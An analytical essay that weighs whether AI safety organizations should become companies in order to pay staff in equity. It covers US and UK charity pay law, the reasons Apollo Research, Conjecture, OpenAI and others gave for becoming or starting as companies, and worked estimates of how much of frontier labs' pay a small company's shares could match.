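# Equity pay as a reason for AI safety organizations to become companies

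## Why a nonprofit cannot pay its staff in shares

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Safety organizations are separate, much smaller groups whose main purpose is to reduce the risks from AI. Some do research, some work on policy, and some are evaluators, which test a lab's models or examine its safety practices. Most are nonprofits that depend on donations, but a few have become companies. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026), for example, announced in January that it was making the change.

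Organizations give several reasons for such a step, and one of them concerns pay. A company can give its staff equity, meaning an ownership stake in the form of shares, share units or options to buy shares. A nonprofit cannot. Carol, who works at Manifund, a nonprofit that channels donations to AI safety projects, makes the point in the essay *Don't default to nonprofit*: companies can put equity into their pay packages and can pay market rates with less scrutiny, which helps them to hire the best people. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

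1. Frontier labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity.
2. A nonprofit cannot issue equity.
3. Researchers who could work in either place therefore tend to choose the labs.
4. A company can issue equity.
5. So a safety organization that wants those researchers should become a company.

The sections below test each step, starting with steps 2 and 4, which are questions of law. Step 5 also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that shares in a small safety company are worth enough to a researcher to compete with shares in a lab.

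### How equity works for an employee

A share is a fraction of a company's ownership. It normally carries a vote, a claim on any profit the company pays out, and a claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company or it closes.

Suppose a safety company has 10 million shares and offers a new researcher 50,000 of them, or 0.5%. An investor has just bought in at $4 a share, so on paper the company is worth $40 million and the researcher's grant is worth $200,000. The shares vest over four years, meaning that the researcher comes to own a quarter of them at the end of each year. Someone who leaves after two years keeps 25,000 shares and loses the rest. Spread over the four years, the grant adds $50,000 a year to the researcher's salary.

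Now the company raises $20 million by selling 2.5 million new shares at $8 each. This brings the total to 12.5 million shares, so the researcher's 50,000 shares fall from 0.5% of the company to 0.4%, which is called dilution. The grant's value still rises to $400,000, because the share price has doubled. If the new investor had paid only $2 a share, the grant's value would have dropped to $100,000.

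Many companies instead give options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the share price on the day of the grant. If the researcher has 50,000 options at $4, she gains $200,000 if the shares reach $8. If the shares fall to $3, the options are not worth using, whereas an employee who held 50,000 shares would still have $150,000. A share unit is simply a promise to hand over a share when the unit vests.

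The stated value of a share grant is only an estimate until somebody buys the shares. Shares are liquid if the holder can sell them soon at a known price, on a stock exchange or in a company buyback. Shares in a young private company often have no buyer for years, and the company may fail in the meantime. Two grants valued at $200,000 in their offer letters can therefore be worth very different amounts to the people who receive them.

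### Nonprofits, fiscal sponsors and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for its work and end the year with a surplus, but it has to keep the surplus for its purpose. In the United States, most nonprofits in this field are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. They are exempt from federal income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income.

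Many young projects are not separate legal entities. They work under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for the project under its own tax exemption, employs the staff and does the accounting, usually for a percentage of those donations. The project's researchers are therefore employees of a charity, so the limits on what charities can pay apply to them too.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. Like other companies, a PBC can sell shares to investors, give them to staff and pay dividends. Carol concedes that there are few legal means of making a PBC put the public benefit first, though the form does give directors some protection against investors who press for profit.

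An organization that gives up charitable status loses the ability to take tax-deductible donations. A donor who pays tax at 37% can give a charity the whole of $100 of income, but can give a company only the $63 left after tax. Carol calculates that the charity therefore receives 59% more from the same income. Carol thinks a company's better chance of growing large outweighs this, which may be right for a firm with customers but is much less obvious for a group that will still depend mainly on grants.

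### The non-distribution rule as a reason for trust

Henry Hansmann, a law professor, set out the best-known economic theory of nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). The theory treats the absence of owners as the reason the form exists. It centres on the non-distribution rule, which bars a nonprofit from paying out its surplus to those who control it.

Hansmann asked why anyone would want to buy from a nonprofit. His answer, as Hwang and Lund (2025) summarize it in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, starts with services that buyers cannot easily judge or bargain over. A patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency cannot shop around, and parents may find it hard to tell how well a college teaches. A seller in such a market can cut quality and keep the savings, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. If the people in charge cannot pocket the savings, they have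 less reason to cut quality, and buyers have some reason to trust them.

Evaluation of AI models looks like a service of this kind, because someone who reads that a model passed an outside test can seldom rerun the test and has to rely on the evaluator's care and honesty. On Hansmann's account, the rule that stops a nonprofit evaluator from offering shares is also a reason to believe its reports. His account does not fit exactly, since he had paying customers in mind and most people who rely on an evaluation have not paid for it.

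*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects the theory outright. It argues that even if a nonprofit's managers cannot take the gains from shoddy work as income, they can take them as leisure, because shoddy work requires less effort. It also argues that nonprofit status does not separate honest providers from dishonest ones, since adopting it costs an untrustworthy and inefficient provider even less than it costs a trustworthy one.

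Hwang and Lund take a milder position. They point out that contract failure cannot be the whole story, because nonprofits also own breweries, sweet makers and furniture chains, whose goods customers can judge well. They propose that a clear purpose partly substitutes for shareholders by restraining managers and giving employees a reason to work hard. If they are right, a strong mission already gives a nonprofit's staff some of the motivation that a start-up tries to buy with shares.

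The point about leisure seems weaker for people who accepted lower pay because they care about the work, but it is still a fair reason not to treat nonprofit status as proof of quality. Hansmann's theory still supports the narrower claim that a rise in a nonprofit's value doesn't make anyone there richer, and this section needs only that claim.

### What US law lets a charity pay

Congress first wrote a version of the non-distribution rule into tax law in 1909. Under the present wording, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), an organization qualifies under section 501(c)(3) only if no part of its net earnings "inures to the benefit of any private shareholder or individual". Lawyers call a breach private inurement, which means using a charity's earnings or assets to benefit an insider. An insider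 is anyone with real influence over the organization, whatever their job title. Any amount of private inurement, however small, is grounds for revoking the charity's tax exemption.

A share is worth money because its holder may receive part of the company's profits and part of the proceeds if it is sold or closed. A charity can offer neither. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) lists dividends as an example of inurement, the prohibited transfer of a charity's earnings to insiders. A charity's founding documents must also dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose if it dissolves. A share in a charity could therefore yield little more than a perk such as free admission. The Congressional Research Service mentions an unusual 1998 case in which the IRS let a tax-exempt fair give its shareholders free passes, because the passes helped draw visitors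 and did not distribute earnings.

The ban on inurement covers only insiders, and a junior researcher may not be one, but the wider ban on private benefit covers everyone. A charity may serve private interests only incidentally, as a by-product of its public work. The rule about dissolution also applies no matter who holds the shares.

A charity may pay anyone, including insiders, a reasonable salary for their work. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024) defines reasonable pay as what similar enterprises, "whether taxable or tax-exempt", would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances, so a charity's board may consider what companies pay. In a 1969 ruling, the IRS accepted a radiologist's pay where the hospital had agreed it at arm's length, the radiologist did not control the hospital, and the amount was not excessive compared with what radiologists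 with similar duties and patient numbers earned elsewhere. A safety organization that wanted to use lab salaries in the same way would have to argue that a frontier lab is a similar enterprise, which is easier to argue about the work itself than about the employer's size and finances.

Under the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption*, an insider's pay is presumed reasonable if board members without a conflict of interest approve it beforehand, rely on data about comparable pay, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS can then overturn the decision only if it has enough evidence against the board's data.

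Bonuses are lawful on the same terms, and a cap makes those terms easier to meet. An IRS training document, reproduced as Horty Springer's *Rebuttal Presumption Checklist*, describes how a board can approve capped variable pay. The board finds data showing that a fixed sum would be reasonable, then records that sum and the most the contract could pay in salary and bonus together. If the data support $500,000, for example, the board could offer a salary of $350,000 and a bonus of up to $150,000.

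Until 1996, the IRS's only specific sanction for inurement was to revoke the charity's tax exemption, a drastic penalty for one inflated salary. Section 4958 of the tax code added a tax on "excess benefits", the amount by which an insider's benefit exceeds the value of what the charity gets in return. If a charity pays its chief executive $600,000 for work that would ordinarily command $400,000, the excess is $200,000. The executive must repay the excess and also owes a tax of 25% of it, or $50,000. If the executive does not repay the excess in time, a further tax of 200%, or $400,000, falls due. Any director or officer who knowingly approved the deal may owe 10% of the excess, which here is $20,000, the maximum for each transaction.

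The section applies to people with substantial influence over the organization, and to their families. Voting board members and chief executives count automatically. For everyone else, the IRS weighs the facts. Founding the organization, or running a part of it that makes up a substantial share of its work, is evidence of influence, while having no part in management decisions is evidence against it. Most researchers whom a safety organization might recruit from a lab would not be covered. But if a charity imitates equity by basing a person's pay mainly on revenue from its activities, that is also a sign of influence.

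**Section 4960** has applied to ordinary researchers since 2026. The 2017 tax law created this tax on pay above $1 million a year. The rate is the corporate tax rate, currently 21%, and the organization pays the tax rather than the employee. At first it covered only an organization's five highest-paid employees and anyone who had been among them in an earlier year from 2017 on. The July 2025 tax law removed that limit. The IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026) confirms that "covered employee" means any employee for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. The IRS plans exceptions for people who work only limited hours for the charity or are not paid by it. It also interprets the change as not retroactive, so someone who left before 2026 is covered only if the old rule already covered them.

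A charity that pays a researcher $1.5 million owes $105,000 in tax on the $500,000 above the threshold, so the researcher costs it $1,605,000 before payroll taxes and benefits. For ten such researchers, the tax is $1.05 million on a payroll of $15 million. Under the old rule, it would have been half that if no one were carried over from earlier years. The extra 7% is a small burden compared with raising the $15 million. Whether the pay is reasonable is a separate legal question.

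Switching to the other common type of American nonprofit, the social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4), would not help. These organizations have more freedom to take part in politics, but they face the same ban on inurement and the same two taxes.

UK charities that are companies are normally "limited by guarantee", which means they have no share capital and so cannot give staff shares either. The main difference is that an American charity may pay its directors a reasonable sum, while a charity in England and Wales may pay its trustees only if its governing document, the Charity Commission, a court or the Charities Act 2011 allows it. This makes it harder for a founder to have both a salary and a vote on the board. Staff who are not trustees can earn market salaries, and the UK has no counterpart to the section 4960 tax.

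### High pay without shares

Carol's remark about hiring was that companies can offer equity and have more latitude to pay market rates. People often treat these as one claim, but only the first involves a legal ban, which prevents nonprofits from offering equity. The difference in salaries is a matter of degree. A charity has to justify what it pays its leaders, and its public tax return lists its best-paid staff, so donors may complain about a salary even when it is legal.

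A grantmaker at Longview, a philanthropic advisory group, draws the same distinction in a reply to Carol's essay. The grantmaker writes that nonprofits can pay higher salaries and that what counts as reasonable should rise with the size of the charity, noting that the head of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. The section 4960 tax on that salary would be about $147,000. But the very highest pay in companies comes largely as equity, which the grantmaker calls "the harder hurdle".

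In the earlier example, the researcher's shares were worth $50,000 a year on paper. A charity could add $50,000 to the salary instead, and many people would prefer that, since shares can become worthless if the company fails. But the charity has to raise the $50,000, whereas the company can issue shares without spending cash. A charity also cannot match the potential gain. If the company's shares rise from $4 to $40, the grant is worth $2 million, which is more than a bonus with a reasonable cap could pay. So the legal ban on paying staff in shares matters most to a safety organization that is short of cash or wants to hire people who hope to get rich. If a well-funded one is losing candidates over salary, it has a budget problem, which becoming a company would not by itself solve.

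Step 5 also claims more than steps 1 to 4 support. A nonprofit can own a company that issues shares. Hwang and Lund cite the brewer Carlsberg as a business controlled by a nonprofit foundation. An American charity could not use such a company to funnel extra money to its own leaders, because if the charity holds more than half the company's stock, the IRS treats benefits from the company as benefits from the charity. But a researcher at the company could own real shares in it while the nonprofit kept control. To offer equity, the organization would then need only to own a company, which is a smaller change than becoming one.

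## Reasons organizations gave for becoming companies

In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company it controlled and said openly that one purpose was to offer employees a stake. None of the safety organizations discussed below gave that reason for becoming a company or starting as one. Most wanted money from investors.

An organization might become a company to sell shares to investors, to earn revenue from customers, or to pay staff partly in shares. It can spend investors' money before it has earned anything. Earning revenue doesn't require a change of form, but issuing shares to investors or staff does. These motives are easy to confuse. For example, a founder who talks about attracting talent could mean paying staff in shares or using investors' money to raise salaries.

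### Apollo Research

Apollo Research launched in London in May 2023 with a team of eight, fiscally sponsored by the charity Rethink Priorities. It had enough money to start but expected to fall $1.4 million short in its first year. In its launch post, Apollo said that its salaries were below competitive levels and that it would raise them as it grew, to attract and keep staff.

Apollo knew from the beginning that pay was a problem, but it didn't propose shares as the remedy. It said that whether it tried a for-profit form would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both earned money and improved safety. It was wary of the incentives that selling such a product would create, and would have preferred donors or governments to pay for everything.

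Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in January 2026. It gave three reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also thought safety research as a whole needed to be much larger, and that a PBC could manage this more easily. Finally, it expected safety tools for frontier AI to become a large market, and it wanted to shape that market. It did not mention staff equity or any other pay.

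The first of these reasons is incomplete, since a nonprofit can also bill a lab for an evaluation. But a nonprofit has difficulty funding growth before that income arrives, and investors can provide the money. Apollo raised a seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares, led by the venture capital firm 50Y. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take, though Apollo did not give the amount. The money pays for a new product team, which is starting with tools to monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still partly funds Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

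Apollo also had to buy the intellectual property it wanted to move to the new company. It hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit that amount. Without a fair price, the company's shareholders would have gained at a charity's expense, which the ban on private benefit forbids. Apollo had not settled the details of the nonprofit's future, but said that the remaining funds would go to the nonprofit's original mission, for example to building up the field of evaluations.

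Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, published a longer and more personal argument, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), alongside the announcement. He argues that some tools can both make a profit and reduce the risks from AI systems able to automate safety research. If AI takes over much of the economy, companies will need ways to supervise it, and he thinks the market for these could be comparable to the market for IT security, which he puts at 5–10% of the IT market.

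Much of the essay is about the cost of computing. Hobbhahn expects safety researchers to automate much of their own work, and thinks an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for this in 2026 or 2027. He would not be surprised if computing became Apollo's largest expense within a few years. Donors could pay for some of it, but he guesses that venture capital moves much faster. Giving staff shares can save cash on salaries, but the saving is small compared with a computing bill of that size.

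Hobbhahn calls talent a "core blocker", by which he means knowledge of the risks. The people who understand the risks best mostly work at nonprofits or frontier labs, so he expects a company that cares only about profit to build worse safety tools. He doesn't discuss how to pay people with this knowledge.

He had come closer to the subject in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), which he wrote during a hiring round that drew far more good applicants than Apollo could employ. He guessed that the whole field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs, depending on how much training employers were willing to provide. He granted that the labs had more money and could probably hire anyone they wanted away from a new organization, and he listed high salaries among the reasons experienced mentors stayed at the labs. But he wanted to fix a shortage of jobs, and he discussed venture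 capital as a way to fund them.

Equity appeared in Apollo Research's job advertisements around the time it became a company. Its advertisement for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, online in October 2025, offered £100,000 to £200,000 a year and benefits such as free meals and a training budget, but no equity. By February 2026 it was advertising a research job with the same salary range plus equity. If the two jobs are comparable, Apollo added equity without reducing the salary.

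The January announcement didn't mention equity, but this is weak evidence about Apollo's motives. Start-ups give staff shares so routinely that Apollo may have seen nothing to announce. Founders also have a reason to say little about equity, because they tend to hold the most of it and people who donated to the earlier nonprofit may dislike that. The advertisement doesn't prove that equity was a motive either. Once Apollo had shares, it would have been odd not to offer them to recruits, whatever its reason for becoming a company.

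Apollo said in 2023 that its first choice was full philanthropic or public funding, with which it could have remained a nonprofit with no shares to give. This preference suggests that equity was not what first drew Apollo towards becoming a company, though it may have changed its mind later as its market grew and it had to compete for more staff.

### Investors' money as the usual reason

Luthien, a much smaller safety group, announced its change to a company in 2026 and was blunter about the practical pressures. It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that requires its members to be for-profits. It said grants arrived too slowly because companies were adopting coding agents quickly, and it needed to release products soon to influence that market. The IRS had not yet decided whether donations to Luthien would be tax-deductible, so by becoming a company it gave up only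 the prospect of that tax advantage.

Luthien mentioned shares only as a way for its founders to keep control. Their shares carry seven times the usual voting rights. If every other share carries one vote, the founders can outvote all other shareholders as long as they own more than an eighth of the company.

Ought, a nonprofit research group, sold the intellectual property behind its research assistant Elicit to a new public benefit corporation at an independently assessed value, so that Elicit could raise money and grow (Ought, 2023). Elicit raised $9 million in seed funding, and Ought kept a stake in the company.

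Some founders started with a company rather than a nonprofit. Conjecture (2022), a London start-up, was founded to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its founders wrote that a company with products would let them raise investment quickly and keep as much freedom as possible to expand that research. They also kept complete control of the company. They told applicants that pay was competitive with FAANG, a group of large American technology companies, but did not mention shares.

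Connor Leahy, one of Conjecture's founders, said in adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022) that they had wanted an investment of at least $10 million as soon as possible. He said that grantmakers were not generally interested in giving that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas, and that their money came with more conditions than venture capitalists' money did. If two large philanthropic funders offered Conjecture $200 million a year for alignment research, he said, its strategy would change. This is some evidence that the founders did not choose to form a company mainly to give staff shares. Leahy did expect a shortage of talent to be the main limit on Conjecture's growth within five years, but the remedy he described was to build pipelines that would supply more talent.

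Eric Ho, later chief executive of Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inner workings of AI models, came closest to making the hiring argument. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), he said that for-profits could attract "a different pool of talent" and, with venture capital, could grow without depending on donors. He had already co-founded a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, so he knew what start-ups offer their staff. But he did not say why these people would prefer a company. They might want shares or simply prefer building products to writing papers.

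Hobbhahn warned in a reply to Ho's post that it is easy to justify each step towards profit as good for the organization's growth or talent, and that the justification is sometimes correct. But the steps are hard to reverse, he wrote, because some investors will have come only for the product and some employees will only want to ship things. Apollo became a company about two years later. In his 2026 essay, Hobbhahn still named motivated reasoning as a danger that worried him personally. He gave the example of an evaluator that begins selling tests of what models can do because labs pay more for those than for safety tests.

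The public record therefore suggests that these organizations became companies mainly to raise capital. Revenue appears to have been the second motive, partly because investors expect a product that sells. Paying staff in shares may also have mattered to some founders, but they did not publicly give it as a reason.

### OpenAI's "startup-like equity"

OpenAI is the exception, and it was already trying to build the most capable AI systems rather than working mainly on safety. In March 2019 it announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which would employ most of its roughly 100 staff while the original nonprofit kept control (OpenAI, 2019). It expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people". The structure would let it raise investment and "attract employees with startup-like equity".

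Unlike equity in an ordinary start-up, OpenAI's equity had capped returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Employees' returns were also capped, at a level OpenAI agreed with each holder in advance. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of stakeholders and the mission might conflict, such as payouts to investors and employees.

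Hiring was an explicit reason for the change, but it was connected to a much larger need for cash, which offering shares to staff would not have met. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* cites an earlier estimate that the company would have to raise about $10 billion for "compute and talent".

OpenAI has since removed the ceiling on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company became a public benefit corporation under changes announced in October 2025, and all its stockholders now share proportionally in any rise in its value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and holds shares on the same terms.

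OpenAI's example is weak evidence of whether equity would work as well for a safety organization. OpenAI could offer recruits a share in a company that hoped to build the most valuable technology in the world, while a firm that sells evaluations or monitoring tools has much less potential value to share.

### The debate over *Don't default to nonprofit*

The fullest public argument for equity at safety organizations comes from Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026), which lists six advantages of for-profits. The first three are that companies can grow faster, learn more quickly from paying customers, and expand without waiting for a few trusted grantmakers. The fourth is equity and market salaries, and the last two are a culture of getting things done and the chance that successful founders will fund later projects. The paper gives the ability to scale up, not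 equity, as the reason Apollo and Elicit became companies.

The essay also favors leaving some work to nonprofits, including research for publication and public advocacy. It adds that a watchdog for AI labs probably shouldn't take the labs' money. It is unclear whether this applies to Apollo, which tests labs' models and which the essay lists among organizations that sell safety services.

Equity came up far more in the comments, but as a way to reward founders rather than to pay researchers. Austin argued that shares give a clear numerical record of who contributed to a success, whereas the founder of a successful nonprofit has to hope that grantmakers notice. Founders who get rich can also back the next set of projects with their own money and experience, as many technology founders do. Austin thought it a pity that Joey Savoie had not become rich from building the charity incubator Charity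 Entrepreneurship and still needed to persuade donors. Austin also asked whether funders and the law would allow someone running a charity that spends $100 million a year to earn a salary to match.

Ben Stewart, the Longview grantmaker, agreed that companies reward extreme success much better than nonprofits do, and thought philanthropy should try to fix this. But he did not accept that pay is a good measure of who deserves credit. Chief executives' pay also reflects their influence over the boards that set it, and Stewart suspected that many senior engineers had contributed more than their chief executive for a tiny fraction of the money. He also replied that Savoie had probably directed far more money through his organizations than he could have expected to earn and donate.

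Stewart also thought the salary question had become narrower than Austin implied. If charities can already pay their leaders around a million dollars a year or somewhat more, the question is whether founders should get even more. Stewart thought perhaps they should, but found this argument weaker than one that assumes they are still badly paid.

At the imaginary company in the previous section, valued at $40 million, the researcher's 0.5% was worth $50,000 a year over four years. A founder's 25% would be worth $10 million, or $2.5 million a year. A charity's board could defend an extra $50,000 a year in salary far more easily than an extra $2.5 million. Equity is therefore much harder to replace for founders than for the researchers they hire, although the usual argument for it is about hiring researchers.

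Stewart's main objection to for-profits was that very large profits and very large benefits to the world are both rare, and that the choices leading to one seldom lead to the other. A founder usually has to be obsessed with a goal to reach either extreme, and nobody can put two goals first. Stewart acknowledged exceptions, and a safety tool that every AI company needs might be one. But the objection applies especially to equity pay, because shares make employees rich only if the company does extremely well commercially. The more a safety company relies on equity to attract people, the more of its staff will want it to choose profit when profit conflicts with benefiting the world.

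The other disagreement was about how scarce donations will be. People who became wealthy through Anthropic and OpenAI may soon donate a lot of new money. Stewart expected this to make grants larger and faster, so that ambitious nonprofits could grow and pay better. Carol doubted it and suspected that grantmakers hold back mainly because they fear funding harmful or poor projects, a fear that more money would not remove. Austin reported waiting weeks to months while each of two funders asked why the other wasn't paying.

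Stewart used a rough calculation to answer the claim that venture capital works better than philanthropy. Venture capital firms worldwide invest perhaps $4 million to $8 million a year per employee. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, gives away about $5.9 million per employee, assuming $1 billion in grants and 170 staff. By these rough estimates, the venture industry is bigger but not obviously more efficient, so philanthropy might be able to grow by hiring more grantmakers.

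If Stewart is right about funding, safety organizations will need investors less, and equity will matter mainly for rewards too large for a charity to pay. But if nonprofits stay short of cash while donors have plenty, as Carol expects, shares will remain useful even for ordinary hires.

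## The pay gap and how much of it a small company's shares can close

Judging by average pay at frontier labs, a researcher who turns one down gives up at least several hundred thousand dollars a year, most of it in equity. A small safety company can also use equity to hire, but on ordinary assumptions its shares replace less than a tenth of what the lab would have given.

### What frontier labs pay

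Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Before the sale, it had to disclose how much equity its staff held. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, the average option was worth about $80, so the options were worth roughly $144 billion and the other awards at least $91 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

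New recruits should not expect $44 million, because staff built up these holdings over several years and most of the value comes from the rise in the share price after they received them. An employee with 100,000 options exercisable at $2.91 had a paper gain of $8 million on the day of the listing. New recruits now receive shares at close to the market price, so any gain depends on the price rising further.

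Employees' holdings also vary widely around the average. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the workforce, the median employee probably holds around $10 million or less, under a quarter of the average.

Anthropic's accounts are a better guide to yearly pay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*, the company recorded $1.07 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $200,000 per employee that quarter, or $800,000 a year.

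This figure is probably too low. Accountants normally value a grant on the day the employee receives it and spread the cost over the vesting period, so much of the $1.07 billion is likely to reflect share prices well below $83. Anthropic also had $32.3 billion of pay in share units that it had not yet recorded as a cost. That comes to $6.1 million per employee, or about $1.5 million a year if the units vest over four years. Some of this pay may be for past work, because private companies often issue units that vest only after a listing and record no cost until then.

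Staff can sell a good part of these holdings fairly soon. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic announces its results for 2026. An employee with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million more within months, if the price holds. Even before the listing, lab shares were far easier to sell than those of most private companies. *AI liquidity* (Wilson 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June through tenders, in which a company or its investors offer to buy shares from employees.

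Anthropic also matches its staff's donations to charity. It recorded a $2.0 billion charge for this in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which reports on the company's amended filing of 2 November. That is nearly twice the share pay it recorded for the same quarter. A researcher who plans to give shares away would count the matching money as part of the offer, and a small company could hardly offer the same.

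OpenAI employed an average of 110 people in the UK in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, according to its British accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* puts salaries at £87 million of this and shares at £168 million. Per person, that is £791,000 in cash and £1.53 million in shares, or roughly $1.04 million and $2.0 million. Average pay doubled from £1.1 million the year before to £2.3 million.

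These averages include the London office's sales, marketing and government affairs staff as well as its AI researchers, who are paid the most, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). A senior researcher there may well earn more than £2.3 million. But 2025 was an exceptional year for hiring, in which Meta was reportedly offering a few people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Companies normally include bonuses in the salary figure in their accounts, so the £791,000 may be well above the base salary in an ordinary OpenAI job offer.

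An offer of $500,000 a year in lab shares is a conservative benchmark for a small company's equity, because it is below Anthropic's recorded average and a quarter of the average at OpenAI's London office.

### What safety organizations pay

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what frontier models can do and how well developers can monitor them. In April 2025 it advertised research jobs at $158,000 to $276,000 a year. By March 2026 the range in its job posting *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000, and METR said it might pay exceptional researchers much more.

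METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement that was online in June 2026, lists a still higher range of $286,000 to $503,000. Both ends are about 80% higher than in April 2025. This may not be a further raise, because the job board marked the advertisement as three months old. The job is also somewhat different, since it involves running METR's evaluations on new models and has less open-ended research than the job in the other advertisement.

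METR's *Careers* lists "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" among the benefits but does not list equity. METR also matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which could add $20,000 a year for someone earning $250,000.

METR's claim about base salaries is plausible for many jobs, but the London accounts suggest that it does not hold for total cash pay at the top. OpenAI's cash pay in London averages $1.04 million, about twice the $503,000 at the upper end of METR's range. With shares included, someone earning $503,000 at METR would make about $2.6 million a year less than OpenAI's London average, and shares account for about four-fifths of that gap.

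Apollo Research kept its advertised salary range at £100,000 to £200,000 when it began to offer equity, and the amount of equity is not public. The top of that range is a quarter of the average cash pay at OpenAI's London office, so Apollo's shares would have to be worth about £600,000 a year to close the gap in cash alone, and more to match OpenAI's shares as well.

| Employer | Cash per year | Equity per year | Who the figures cover |
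|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Not separated out | About $800,000 recorded, probably more in practice | Average for all staff |
| OpenAI UK, 2025 | £791,000 ($1.04 million) | £1.53 million ($2.0 million) | Average for all staff |
| METR, 2026 | $286,000–503,000 | None | Advertised research jobs |
| Apollo Research, 2026 | £100,000–200,000 | Some, amount not public | Advertised research job |

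A nonprofit could in principle pay cash instead of shares. Adding $500,000 to a METR salary of $400,000 would bring it to $900,000, just below the level at which the extra tax on high nonprofit pay begins. The nonprofit would have to raise the extra $500,000 every year for each person. Whether a company can do better depends on what its shares are worth.

### Valuing a small company's offer

An employee can estimate the yearly value of a share grant with a simple formula:

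**Yearly value = stake × (1 − dilution) × expected sale value ÷ years of vesting**

The stake is the percentage of the company that the grant represents today, and dilution is the proportion of that stake that later share issues will take away. The expected sale value is a probability-weighted average across all possible outcomes for the company, counting a stock exchange listing as a sale.

Take again the imaginary safety company with 10 million shares and a $40 million valuation, which offered a researcher 50,000 shares, or 0.5%, vesting over four years. Its future here is invented too. Later investment rounds double the number of shares, so the stake falls to 0.25%. The researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that the company sells for $1 billion, a 15% chance that it sells for $100 million and an 80% chance that the shares end up worth nothing. The calculation then has three steps:

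1. The expected sale value is 5% of $1 billion plus 15% of $100 million, which is $50 million plus $15 million, or $65 million.
2. The researcher's 0.25% of $65 million is $162,500.
3. Over four years, that is about $41,000 a year.

The grant therefore covers about 8% of the $500,000 a year in shares that the lab offers. For the grant to match the lab's shares, 0.25% of the company would have to be worth $2 million on average, which would require an expected sale value of $800 million, twelve times the value in the example.

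At the price investors paid, the grant is worth $50,000 a year, close to the $41,000 that the formula gives with these guesses. Elicit's $9 million seed round gives a similar figure. If its investors received a fifth of the company, which is common at that stage, they valued it at $45 million, and a 0.5% stake would have been worth $56,000 a year.

Giving ten researchers $500,000 each a year in shares for four years would take $20 million of equity, half of a company worth $40 million. Start-ups often set aside about 10% to 20% of their shares for all their staff. These shares reduce the founders' and investors' stakes, and they will not agree to give half the company to ten people.

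As a company grows, it gives new recruits smaller percentages, which limits how much a higher valuation helps it match the lab's offer. At a $400 million valuation, a 0.5% stake would match that offer on paper. But a company of that size might offer a researcher only 0.1%, which would match it only at a valuation of $2 billion.

### What would change the answer

Some assumptions in the example matter much more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one at a time while the rest stay the same.

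| Assumption | In the example | Needed to reach $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's stake | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Chance of a $1 billion sale | 5% | 78.5% |
| Price in the best outcome | $1 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Dilution | 50% | Not possible: with no dilution at all, the grant is worth $81,000 a year |

A stake of 6.2% is more like a founder's than an employee's, and two such grants would use up more than a tenth of the company. A 78.5% chance of a billion-dollar sale isn't credible when investors have just valued the company at $40 million, because they would have paid far more for their shares if they believed it.

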